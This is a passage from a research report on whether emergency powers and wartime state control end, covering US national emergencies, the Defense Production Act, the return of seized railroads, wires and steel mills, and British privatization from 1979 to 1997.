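Lührmann and Rooney controlled for economic development, inequality and other factors, but a democracy in trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to decline. The title of the 2019 version acknowledges this by comparing a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

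Patrick Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made domestic events but not with those declared after natural disasters. An earthquake can strike a stable democracy as easily as a weak one, so if emergency powers were harmful in themselves, some decline should have appeared after disasters too. The finding therefore favors the view that emergencies are often a symptom of a democracy already in trouble. It does not prove this, because a leader facing riots has more reason to use the powers against opponents than a leader facing a flood. Peltz also found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

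### COVID-19 and the dating of an ending

The COVID-19 pandemic should be the best test of whether emergency powers end, since nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over the virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt's 2021 article found that political incentives largely explained which governments declared one, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. But the article covered only the first wave, when it was too early to tell whether the powers would end.

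Most of the other comparisons have the same gap. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* forecast a high risk of democratic decline in 48 countries. One example was Hungary, whose parliament had let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, whereas in the earlier data they had been more common among autocracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law. A possible explanation is that democratic constitutions set tighter limits, which a government in a hurry breaks more easily.

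The end of such an emergency is also hard to date. A dataset that records only declarations would miss the start of many emergency powers, and therefore their end. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees without ever declaring an emergency, and India imposed a national lockdown by decree. The ICNL's *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?*, which draws on a legal tracker of pandemic measures, counts 175 countries that enacted emergency measures, far more than the 99 that had declared emergencies by May 2020. It warns that some of these measures may stay in law after the threat has passed, as happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

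Researchers can also make the opposite error of recording an emergency as over when it ended only formally. France ended its post-2015 state of emergency in 2017, but parliament first wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five formerly stable democracies that had become more autocratic and found that their governments also relied on powers that worked like emergency powers but were not legally defined as such. Constitutions are of little help in identifying these cases. According to *Permanent Emergency*, a 2026 law-journal post, they focus far more on how an emergency may begin than on how it must end.

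None of these datasets tracks individual firms. Bjørnskov and Voigt's index records whether a constitution lets the executive expropriate property in an emergency, but not whether a government took a particular factory or gave it back. National spending totals cannot show this either.

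## The record of emergency laws that must be renewed

Statutes and presidential notices are dated, so legal records can show the exact day a government gained or lost a power over firms. The American record is especially useful because Congress has put time limits on many of the emergency powers it grants. A president must renew each declared national emergency every year, and Congress must keep renewing its main law for directing industry.

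### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, four national emergencies were still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banks in 1933, Harry Truman one over Korea in 1950, and Richard Nixon two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together they kept several hundred statutory powers available. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that depended on them after two years. For later emergencies, it required the president to declare the emergency publicly and name the statutes to be used. An emergency now lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the preceding 90 days.

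Presidents have mostly combined such declarations with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once a president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the president block property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It grew out of the 1917 authority over gold and foreign exchange that Roosevelt used to close the banks.

The 1976 act originally let a majority of both houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's signature. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, as Diamond (2026) recounts in *One Emergency After Another*. A resolution ending an emergency now goes to the president like any other bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override a veto.

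Congress first tested the new arrangement in 2019, over the emergency at the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Donald Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

Congress could not end Trump's border emergency, but Joe Biden did when he became president. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table of all 91 declarations up to June 2026, Trump renewed the emergency on January 15, 2021, and Biden ended it five days later. Trump declared it again on the day he returned to office in 2025. Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the one over COVID-19 in April 2023, and Biden signed that resolution.

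### How long declared emergencies last

In late June 2026, 47 of the 91 emergencies were clearly in force and 33 had ended. The table leaves the status of another seven unclear. Presidents neither renewed nor formally ended the remaining four, which should have lapsed after a year.

| Declared | Number | In force in June 2026 | Ended | Unclear, or never renewed or ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
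| 1979–1999 | 28 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| 2000–2009 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2010–2019 | 18 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020–June 2026 | 28 | 17 | 3 | 8 |

Half of the 47 emergencies had lasted more than eleven years, and twelve had lasted more than twenty. Older emergencies have had more time to end, so it is fairer to compare them at the same age. Excluding unclear cases, 11 of the 27 emergencies declared before 2000 lasted at least ten years, compared with 23 of the 27 declared between 2000 and June 2016. By the renewal arithmetic given earlier, an emergency's chance of surviving each year rose from roughly 91 percent to roughly 98 percent.

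Presidents in the 1990s ended four emergencies by declaring new ones to replace them, which explains part of this change. Without those four, 11 of 23 early emergencies lasted ten years, still far below the later figure.

The problems behind the emergencies also changed. Several early emergencies concerned a particular government, and presidents ended them when that government fell or changed course, as with Panama in 1990 and South Africa in 1991. Later presidents also declared emergencies over cyberattacks, human rights abuse and transnational crime, which have no obvious end. So the longer survival of later emergencies may reflect longer-lasting problems as much as any habit of renewal. Most of the emergencies also impose sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote in congressional elections, which makes these emergencies weaker evidence of how long a government would keep control over a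 domestic industry.

U.S. presidents have declared three national emergencies over Iran. The first, in November 1979, blocked Iranian government property. Jimmy Carter declared the second in April 1980 to forbid further transactions. He revoked its prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency itself in place, and no president seems to have renewed or ended it. Bill Clinton declared the third in 1995, over Iran's oil industry, and later presidents expanded it six times, most recently in February 2026.

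The 1995 emergency also shows that renewal can be a formality. The Brennan Center notes that the emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because the previous renewal had come unusually early and the next came at the normal time. The government carried on as if the emergency were still in force.

### Export controls

The government restricts exports of technology that could have military uses. Congress put an expiry date on the main statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, and repeatedly let it expire. Presidents responded by declaring national emergencies and using the 1977 emergency law to keep the same regulations in force. A Brennan Center table lists six such declarations. The first lasted about two months in 1983. The sixth dates from August 17, 2001, and according to the table, Trump last renewed it in August 2025.

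In 2018 Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, which ended the need for most of this. Presidents have still kept renewing the emergency, saying that a few sanctions provisions of the 1979 act survived its repeal and depend on emergency authority. The reason seems genuine, but those provisions are only a small part of what the emergency once supported.

The export case shows that a law can expire on schedule without ending the controls. The statute expired, but exporters had to follow the same rules under the president's authority. For seventeen years after 2001, a power meant for emergencies supported an ordinary licensing system.

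Nearly all the controls would continue under the 2018 law if a president let the surviving emergency lapse, so the emergency is not the main obstacle to reversal. The controls that would continue include those the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models.

### The tariffs of 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump declared that large trade deficits were a national emergency and imposed tariffs on most of the world under the 1977 law. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026. In an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, the Court held that the 1977 law did not authorize a president to impose tariffs, but it did not decide that there was no emergency.

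Trump's February 20 order ending the tariffs affected measures taken under nine emergencies, including those over Russia, Brazil and Cuba. Another order that day continued a related measure, the suspension of duty-free entry for low-value parcels. On March 24 Trump renewed the trade emergency for another year. The number of emergencies in force had not changed, although importers no longer paid the tariffs.

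Judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, but they are willing to decide whether a statute permits what the president did. In his article, Diamond points out that nearly a hundred statutory powers require only a declared emergency, so courts that will not review the declaration have little else to review. He wants them to look harder at whether the stated reason is genuine. They would then have to second-guess the president about foreign threats, which judges usually know less about than the executive does, although they have been willing to do so in some recent cases about the National Guard and offshore wind.

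### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a better test of control over domestic firms. Congress passed it for the Korean War and let four of its seven titles lapse in 1953. Those four had allowed the government to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit.

The other three titles remain. Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, such as the power to obtain information from businesses. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

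Three of the seven titles, or 43 percent, remained in force after 1953. Counting titles is a crude measure, since the power to set every price in the country is surely larger than the power to move an army contract to the front of a queue. The four titles that ended probably contained most of the power.

Theories of lock-in could explain why these particular powers expired. Price and wage ceilings burden nearly every shop and union in the country, so many people had reason to want them gone. A priority order affects far fewer suppliers, whom the government pays, and Title III gives firms money. But the outcome in 1953 would have been the same if Congress had simply learned which powers were useful. Price controls are hard to run for long, while a way to speed up military orders is useful even in peacetime.

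Congress later made part of the retreat permanent. Four sections of the act have no expiry date. One forbids the president to interpret the act as authorizing wage or price controls without a joint resolution of Congress, and another grants the power to review and block foreign investments.

The surviving titles have lapsed at least twice in the past forty years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the United States' war against Iraq. The government instead used an older provision of the military draft law to give defense orders priority. The second lapse, in October and November 2025, coincided with a government shutdown. Congress did not decide in either case that the country could do without the act.

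#### The deadline of September 30, 2026

After the 2025 lapse Congress renewed the act until January 30, 2026, and then until September 30. The House Committee on Financial Services wanted a longer extension with changes. On April 15 it voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, which would renew the act until September 30, 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would do several things:

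- limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies;
- move many Title III decisions from the president to agency officials and the manager of the act's fund;
- raise the cap on uncommitted money in the fund from $750 million to $2 billion;
- drop the rule that Congress must pass a law before the largest purchases and subsidies go ahead;
- set conditions on buying shares in firms.

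The bill would therefore narrow the act in some places and widen it in others. The new limit on Title I may also be weaker than it looks, because a president can declare an emergency alone, and 47 emergencies were in force in June, including one over energy. The limit would most constrain a president who was reluctant to declare another.

By August 13 nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Hill, a House member from Arkansas, proposed simply changing "2026" to "2031" in the act, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Congress passed a much shorter extension in time for the deadline. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced September 30 with December 11, 2026, as part of a package to keep the government funded. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the package by 90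 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

So the act did not lapse on September 30. On October 8 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III of the act.

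### Powers on the books and powers in use

The act's importance has changed a great deal, but the change isn't visible in the list of renewals, and a legal record would show the same three titles throughout. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department then asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, more than twice that total.

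In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a wartime law has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to subsidize industries they favor. The range of uses supports him. Presidents have applied the act to missiles, baby formula, vaccines, clean energy and natural gas, and a Senate bill would add housing to the definition of national defense. But much of the recent growth came because Congress voted the money, not simply because presidents held on to an old power.

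The two kinds of emergency law can also work together. Diamond describes how Trump used the energy emergency declared in January 2025 to waive the 1950 act's limits on Title III investments. The limits still appear in the act, and the emergency declaration alone does not show that it allowed them to be waived.

Some other emergencies remain on the list even though few of their provisions are still in force. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the main provisions of an order protecting Iraqi property but kept the emergency, which Trump renewed in May 2026. The Brennan Center's table gives the Iraq emergency one row, the same as the energy emergency.

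Diamond tries to measure the use of emergency powers by counting executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency," excluding those based on the 1977 law. Trump issued roughly as many of these in the first year of his second term as any earlier president in the data did in four or eight years. This count measures activity better than a list of declarations does, though it gives a minor amendment the same weight as a sweeping new order. It also omits what agencies do without a new presidential order, so it cannot show how often a particular firm had to obey.

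### Whether expiry dates work

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it, so those who want to keep it have to act. Jacob Gersen, an American legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that sunset clauses also let a legislature act while it is still uncertain and reconsider once it knows more.

The September 2026 package suggests how little Congress may reconsider powers when it renews them. The same part of the bill that renewed the Defense Production Act extended eleven other authorities to December 11, among them grain inspection, patent fees and the sharing of information about cyberattacks. The text of one provision, on passport fees, still listed September 30, 2010, as its end date. According to the U.S. Congress, the House took up the package as Senate amendments to a bill on African trade, under a procedure that allows no amendments from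 the floor. A member who objected to one of these powers would have had to vote against funding the government.

A deadline can matter even when Congress renews the power. Bills to renew the Defense Production Act have often included amendments to it, and the approaching deadline presumably helped produce H.R. 7688. The short extension also gives Congress more time to negotiate over that bill.

American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Starting in 1976, about three dozen passed laws that would close public agencies unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Public Administration Review* in 1990 and found that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the system, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. These reviews covered routine agencies, and a legislature might review an emergency power more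 carefully.

Some emergency laws expire. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended on schedule in March 2022, but ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. The Prevention of Terrorism Act, passed in 1974 after bombings in Birmingham, was also temporary. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001, three years after the Northern Ireland peace agreement.

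Three surveillance powers from the Patriot Act and a related law lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on the terms of renewal. But the FBI could still use the powers in investigations it had already opened, and an older, narrower version of the rule on business records came back into force.

An expiry date therefore seems to remove a power reliably only when no other law supplies a substitute. The price controls that lapsed in 1953 are the closest example. When Nixon froze wages and prices in 1971, he could not use the Defense Production Act, so he relied on a statute that Congress had passed in 1970 in the same bill that renewed the act. Congress let that statute expire in 1974.

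## American industries seized in wartime and returned

A statute's expiry shows that a power ended, but not what happened to the firms it covered. The largest American test of whether a government can fully reverse a wartime takeover is the railroads, which the federal government ran for twenty-six months and then returned.

### The railroads under federal control

In early November 1917, more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports, while shippers needed 148,000 more empty ones. The railroad companies were already coordinating through a voluntary War Board, which pooled all equipment east of Chicago later that month. According to Financial History (2024), the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, told Congress a week later that voluntary measures could not do enough. It suggested either suspending most antitrust law, so that the companies could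 operate as one, or having the government take them over. President Woodrow Wilson took them over on December 26.

Wilson put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge of a new Railroad Administration. In his *Report to the President*, McAdoo (1918) counted 2,905 companies with about 1.7 million employees. He gave most of the senior jobs to experienced railroad managers but made them resign from their companies. The officers who stayed with the companies had no part in running trains and worked to protect shareholders and creditors, so each company always had people defending its interests against the government.

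In the Federal Control Act of March 21, the U.S. Congress (1918) set each railroad company's annual rent at up to its average net operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could receive $10 million a year, however the line performed. At that rent, if the government made $13 million from operating it, the Treasury kept $3 million, and if the government made only $4 million, the Treasury paid the other $6 million. Unless the president directed otherwise, the same officers held the money and kept accounts in the same form as before. Congress described the act as emergency legislation and stated that it should not prejudge future policy on railroad ownership.

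In the 1918 act, Congress promised to return the railroads within 21 months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and President Warren Harding did not proclaim a separate treaty with Germany until November 1921, so the government could have kept the railroads under the act until August 1923.

### The cost to the Treasury

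The best contemporary account is *Railroads and Government* (1922) by the Princeton economist Frank Haigh Dixon. He attributes the 1918 deficit of about $200 million to timing, since wage increases took effect from January but higher rates only from about July. The losses grew in 1919, when steel and coal strikes cut traffic.

The government's final estimate, which Time reported after Calvin Coolidge became president, put the cost to the government of running the railroads for twenty-six months at $1,123.5 million. The Treasury still bore much of the risk for six months after the companies got their lines back, because it guaranteed their incomes at a cost of another $536 million. The monthly cost was therefore about $43 million while the government ran the railroads and $89 million in the six months after it stopped.

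Dixon doubted that private managers would have done better, because they would have faced the same demands for higher wages and would have had to borrow at much higher rates than the government. He was more critical of the government's labor policy, which he thought had weakened local discipline and left the companies with serious difficulties.

The two sides also disagreed about the condition of the property. The government had promised to return each railroad in substantially as good repair as before, but nobody had surveyed the lines at the time of the takeover. The companies wanted to compare the physical condition of the track and cars, while officials wanted to compare maintenance spending, adjusted for prices, which was easier to calculate but would miss a decline in the quality of the work. The companies claimed $768 million for poor maintenance. By July 1921 the government had settled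 $226 million of these claims for $68 million, about 30 cents on the dollar.

Dixon reports that unprejudiced experts generally agreed that track and structures were in worse condition than before. Locomotives were in good order, but freight and passenger cars were not. So the railroads came back with most of their working capacity, but it was hard to say how much was missing because no one had surveyed them when the government took over.

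### The fight over the exit

Soon after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control of the railroads for five years, until January 1924. He wanted to keep the question out of the 1920 election and to test unified operation in peacetime. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* records that he also thought 21 months too short to plan and carry out the large improvements the railroads needed. It reproduces a 1919 interview whose headline said that McAdoo foresaw private ownership as the result.

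Dixon expected the opposite. He predicted that by 1924 the companies would owe the government more than they could repay, their cars would be scattered across the country, and their separate organizations would have decayed. He thought nationalization would then be the obvious solution. This is a clear early description of lock-in, though nobody can test the prediction because the extension never happened. The public was tired of wartime controls, and the proposal had almost no popular support.

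The railroad unions wanted public ownership. Their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railroads and lease them to a corporation with no capital of its own. The U.S. president, the operating officials and the other employees would each choose five of its fifteen directors. The government and the employees would split any surplus equally. If the government's half came to more than 5 percent of gross revenue, the ICC would have to cut rates. Plumb thought that government operation of the trains was sure to fail in a democracy. Dixon took the plan seriously but doubted that employees would be efficient and public-spirited enough to make it work. The plan had almost no influence on Congress.

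The railroad executives wanted their lines back under new rules. They proposed that the ICC approve new stocks and bonds, take over all rate-making from the states, and set rates high enough to cover costs and a fair return. Business and shipping interests worked through a conference that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had organized. An association of bondholders, mostly insurance companies, trust companies and savings institutions, also submitted a plan. The final law's section on rates came largely from the Chamber and the bondholders.

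The unions failed to preserve government operation, although theories of lock-in suggest they should have done better. Federal control had given the employees, who numbered almost 1.9 million in 1919, overtime pay and national agreements on working conditions. But the owners still had a legal claim, and their creditors and customers were also well organized.

Officials who run an industry at a loss also have to keep asking the legislature for money, and each request gives opponents a chance to end state control. In early 1919 a Senate filibuster blocked a $750 million appropriation for the Railroad Administration, which had to delay paying its bills and call in loans.

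Wilson announced on December 24, 1919, that he would return the railroads on March 1, 1920. The House and Senate had passed very different bills. The compromise, which Wilson signed on February 28, set the return for the date he had already chosen.

### What the railroads got back

In the *Transportation Act* (1920), Congress ended federal possession of the railroads and provided money for settling accounts. It offered to guarantee the companies their wartime level of income for six months, but 39 of the large railroads declined. According to Dixon, the companies could also borrow from a $300 million fund for up to five years at 6 percent and spread some of their existing debts to the government over ten years.

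Even with this help, the large railroads' net earnings fell in the first year, from $516 million in 1919 to $62 million in 1920, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Memorandum on the Railroad Situation* (1921).

The table compares the main forms of control before, during and after the takeover.

| Form of control | Before the takeover | During federal control | After March 1, 1920 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
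| Title | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Possession | Companies | Government | Companies |
| Rates | ICC could set maximum rates and suspend increases | President could set rates, subject to ICC review after a complaint | ICC could also set minimum rates |
| New stocks and bonds | No federal approval | President's approval | ICC approval |
| Wages | Bargaining, plus the 1916 law on the eight-hour day | Railroad Administration | Bargaining, plus a federal Labor Board |

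Possession returned completely, so its retained share is zero. Regulation ended tighter than before the war. Besides its powers over minimum rates and securities, the ICC could now recapture part of the earnings of the most profitable railroads. It also had to aim for rates that would give the railroads a fair return. (This was only a target, as *USRA and Utah Railroads* notes, and the ICC put it at 5.75 percent in 1922.)

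Much of this growth was under way before 1917. Congress had created the ICC in 1887, let it set future rates in 1906, and strengthened it again in 1910. In 1914 the Supreme Court upheld federal power over some rates within a single state. In July 1916, nine months before the United States entered the war, Congress set up a joint committee to study changes in the ICC's powers, federal incorporation of the railroads, and government ownership.

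The war seems to have affected the timing of railroad regulation more than its direction. Dixon says that advocates of many features of the 1920 act had long been ignored, and that the upheaval after the war made those features easy to enact. This fits the argument that a crisis expands what is politically possible. Federal approval of stocks and bonds is the best candidate for a ratchet, because the president first held that power as a wartime measure and the ICC then received it permanently. But reformers had tried to pass such a law before the war, and by 1919 railroad executives were also asking for it.

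Not all of the new regulation was a burden on the companies. The railroads had fought rate regulation in 1906 with what Dixon calls a reckless publicity campaign, but in 1919 they wanted a regulator that would protect their income. The new law also relaxed earlier limits on pooling traffic and merging lines. A count of federal powers would not show this change.

### Telephones and telegraphs

The US government took over the country's telephone and telegraph companies on July 31, 1918, and returned them exactly one year later. In *The Wires Go to War*, Janson and Yoo (2013) ask why it returned them, when most other countries had government telephone systems and Albert Burleson, the postmaster general in charge of the companies, wanted to keep them. In December 1918 the chairman of the House postal committee proposed that Burleson negotiate to buy the lines.

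Burleson then alienated nearly every group that might have supported him. He raised rates, although many people had expected government ownership to lower them. State regulators obtained injunctions in ten states, but the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, 1919, that the war power overrode their authority. The telegraph workers thought government control had weakened their bargaining position. At hearings in May and June, the companies, the state regulators and a union of telegraph workers all asked Congress to return the wires. The Treasury paid about $13 million to cover the companies' losses.

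The unions in the two industries took opposite positions. Railroad workers had gained from federal control and wanted public ownership, while a union leader told Congress that telegraph workers were "very much committed to private control." This is some evidence that groups judged government control by what it had done for them rather than by a general belief about the state.

Several wartime telephone policies outlasted government control. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, kept the wartime charge for connecting customers. Uniform long-distance rates, under which city callers subsidized rural ones, became standard policy. Burleson had also encouraged rival companies to merge, and Janson and Yoo argue that this helped AT&T regain its monopoly. Its market share rose from below 50 percent in 1907 to 80 percent in 1934. Government control covered only one of those twenty-seven years, so its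 effect is hard to separate from other causes.

In other respects the state ended up weaker. Congress denied federal regulators authority over local telephone rates in 1934, and Janson and Yoo think that memories of Burleson's rule probably contributed. Later proposals for government ownership found little support. Living under federal control seems to have made people less willing to accept it, probably because the higher rates appeared on everyone's bill. Higgs expects such experience to make people more willing.

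### Seized plants, mines and steel mills

In the Second World War, the government mostly seized individual firms to end or prevent strikes. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen seizures in labor disputes. Under a 1943 law, the government had to return a plant within sixty days after output recovered. An Independent Institute article on the steel case counts another twenty-eight properties that President Harry Truman seized between April 1945 and August 1946, some of them entire industries.

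Seizing a company sometimes gave the government little control over it. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the head of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he refused to deal with a union. He still managed most of the company's affairs by telephone, and about 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The government gave the company back within two weeks, seized it again in December after another strike, and returned it for good in October 1945. The government had asked the courts to uphold the seizure, but returning the company made the case moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether it was legal to seize the company.

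The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* lists coal mines among the properties that successive administrations seized. Even a brief mine seizure can have lasting effects. The government took over the soft-coal mines during a strike in May 1946, and the interior secretary, Julius Krug, signed an agreement with the miners' union that created a welfare and retirement fund, financed by a charge on each ton of coal. The owners recovered the mines in mid-1947, and their next contract with the union kept the fund.

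Congress let the 1943 seizure law expire and replaced it in 1947 with the Taft-Hartley Act, which allowed a president to seek a court order delaying a strike for up to eighty days. So when Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, he had no statute like the one Roosevelt had used. He did not use the Defense Production Act's requisition power, which lapsed the following year. Waxman and Weitzman found that his lawyers copied much of their argument about the president's constitutional powers from the Montgomery Ward briefs. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2, and the owners got their mills back.

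The steel case is evidence for one part of Higgs's account and against another. Earlier seizures probably made this one seem more normal to Truman, and they gave his lawyers a ready argument. But the argument failed, and the case became the leading precedent against presidential seizures.

Even so, the government kept a good deal of legal authority to seize property. In an appendix to his opinion in the case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter listed the statutes that had authorized seizures. Congress had repealed several or let them expire, but at least six, passed between 1916 and 1942, had no end date. They covered military suppliers, hydroelectric projects and radio stations, among other things.

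### Plants with no former owner

The synthetic rubber industry was a different problem because the government had built most of it, so the plants had no previous owners to return them to after the war. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off most of the American supply of natural rubber. Washington paid for a large group of new plants, kept title to them, and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run them. Congress passed a law for selling the plants in 1953, and the government sold most of them in 1955, almost ten years after the war ended. The buyers included companies that had operated the plants, so private companies already had much of the necessary skill.

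The sale shows that a government can give up an industry it created, but doing so took much longer than returning a seized one. It was also not guaranteed, since the atomic energy program remained a government monopoly for years after the war.

### How far the cases can be generalized

The owners of the railroads, wire systems, plants and steel mills kept title throughout. This gave them standing to sue and to lobby, and the government would have had to buy the property to keep it. A wartime document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* valued the telephone companies at up to $1.6 billion. Its writer thought the public saw the expected cost of buying the companies as the main obstacle to keeping them. By contrast, the government owned the inland barges and kept them when it returned the railroads.

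Keeping the railroad companies' books separate probably also helped, because each company could recover a recognizable business and claim what the government owed it. The maintenance dispute shows the limits of separate accounts, which recorded what the government had spent on a line but not the condition of the track.

A set return date seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The government returned the railroads before the 21-month period had begun, the wires because Congress repealed the law authorizing the takeover, and the steel mills because of a court ruling. Even without a firm deadline, a promise of return can matter because it gives owners a reason to keep their organizations together and makes an extension look like a broken commitment.

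The cases differ most clearly in what each form of control cost the government. The government gave up running industries at a loss, which required regular appropriations, but expanded its regulation of the railroads, which cost the Treasury far less. This fits the earlier point that a government can keep a rule in force without much money, although railroad regulation was already growing for other reasons.

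These few cases were chosen because the property went back, so they cannot show how often governments return what they take. The owners were mostly American companies with access to Congress and the courts, and the government usually held their property for less than three years. Foreign owners fared worse. During the First World War, the government seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer and sold it to an American firm. It took over General Aniline & Film, a chemical company with German ties, in 1942 and did not sell it until 1965.

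The second appendix to Frankfurter's opinion summarizes presidential seizures up to 1952. Such a list is a better basis than a few famous cases for estimating how often the government returns property. But in most of those seizures the government took possession and left title with the owners, so they are weak evidence about industries that a government has bought outright.

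## British privatization, 1979 to 1997

The British state bought whole industries, merged the companies in them and ran them for decades. Conservative governments sold most of these industries between 1979 and 1997. Few of the old companies still existed by then, so the government had to create new firms and find new owners. However, only a small part of what it sold had come into public ownership because of an emergency.

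### How the industries became public

State ownership in Britain grew for a century before 1945, often under governments unsympathetic to socialism. *The Official History of Privatisation Vol I*, by the economist David Parker, begins with Victorian towns that wanted clean water, gas and trams. By 1900 local councils owned 71 percent of the 229 electricity undertakings. The Post Office took over nearly all the telephones in 1912, and a Conservative government set up the BBC and a state-owned electricity grid in 1926.

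The world wars brought a great deal of state control but few changes of ownership. The government ran the railways during the First World War and gave them back in 1921, after what a thesis by Tarran calls an unexpectedly long time. A royal commission had already begun to consider nationalizing them in 1913. In the Second World War the state controlled labor, materials and production to an unprecedented degree, yet Millward and Singleton (2010), in *The Thin Edge of the Wedge?*, count only three firms that it nationalized: the aircraft builder Short Brothers, the instrument maker S.G. Brown, and the jet engine maker Power Jets. The government assured the House of Lords in 1943 that taking Short Brothers was not "the thin end of the wedge," but it kept the firm for forty-six years.

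The Labour government of 1945 to 1951 carried out the big transfer to state ownership, buying the coal mines, railways, electricity, gas and steel. By 1950 nationalized industries employed about 2.4 million people, slightly over 10 percent of the working population. Nationalization was a party program, and Labour's manifesto promised that public ownership would lower charges, prevent waste and modernize the pits (Labour Party, 1945). *The Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950* (Millward and Singleton, 1995) explains that many moderate and well-informed groups had come to expect economic benefits from nationalization.

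Official inquiries had criticized the running of the coal mines in 1919 and of electricity in 1926, and the public corporation had support in all parties by 1945. The war may still have made voters readier for nationalization, as a supporter of the ratchet thesis could argue. The three wartime firms are therefore a direct test of the thesis, while the post-war industries mainly test whether a state can give up ownership at all.

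| Business | Why the state took it | Taken | First sale | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BP | Oil for the navy | 1914 | 1977 | 63 |
| Short Brothers | Wartime production | 1943 | 1989 | 46 |
| Coal | Party program | 1947 | 1994 | 47 |
| Electricity | Party program | 1948 | 1990 | 42 |
| Gas | Party program | 1949 | 1986 | 37 |
| Rolls-Royce | Bankruptcy | 1971 | 1987 | 16 |
| British Aerospace | Party program | 1977 | 1981 | 4 |

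The state acquired these businesses over sixty-three years, but the first sale of each fell within a span of seventeen. How long the state kept a business seems to have depended much less on why it had acquired it than on when a government that wanted to sell took office. Nearly all of the dozens of British sales followed from one party's run of election victories, so they are not independent tests.

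### The method of sale

A British public corporation had a board and a statute but no shares, so ministers had to turn it into a company before they could sell it. Parliament made British Telecom (BT) a public corporation separate from the Post Office in 1981. According to *British Telecom and Its Privatisation*, the successor company dates from April 1, 1984, and took over the corporation's business on August 6.

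Breaking up BT before selling it would have created more competition. But its accounts did not show what each part of the business earned, and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, later wrote that modern accounting systems were "almost nonexistent" there. The government decided to sell BT whole rather than wait years for better figures. The American railroads, by contrast, had kept separate books under federal control.

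The government then wrote a license for BT and created a regulator, because the sale would otherwise have turned a public monopoly into an unsupervised private one. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed a price cap known as RPI−X, which limited average price increases to the rate of retail price inflation (RPI) minus a set percentage (X). With inflation at 5 percent and X at 3, BT could raise its regulated prices by an average of 2 percent. If its costs rose by less, it kept the difference until the regulator next reviewed the cap, so it had a reason to cut waste.

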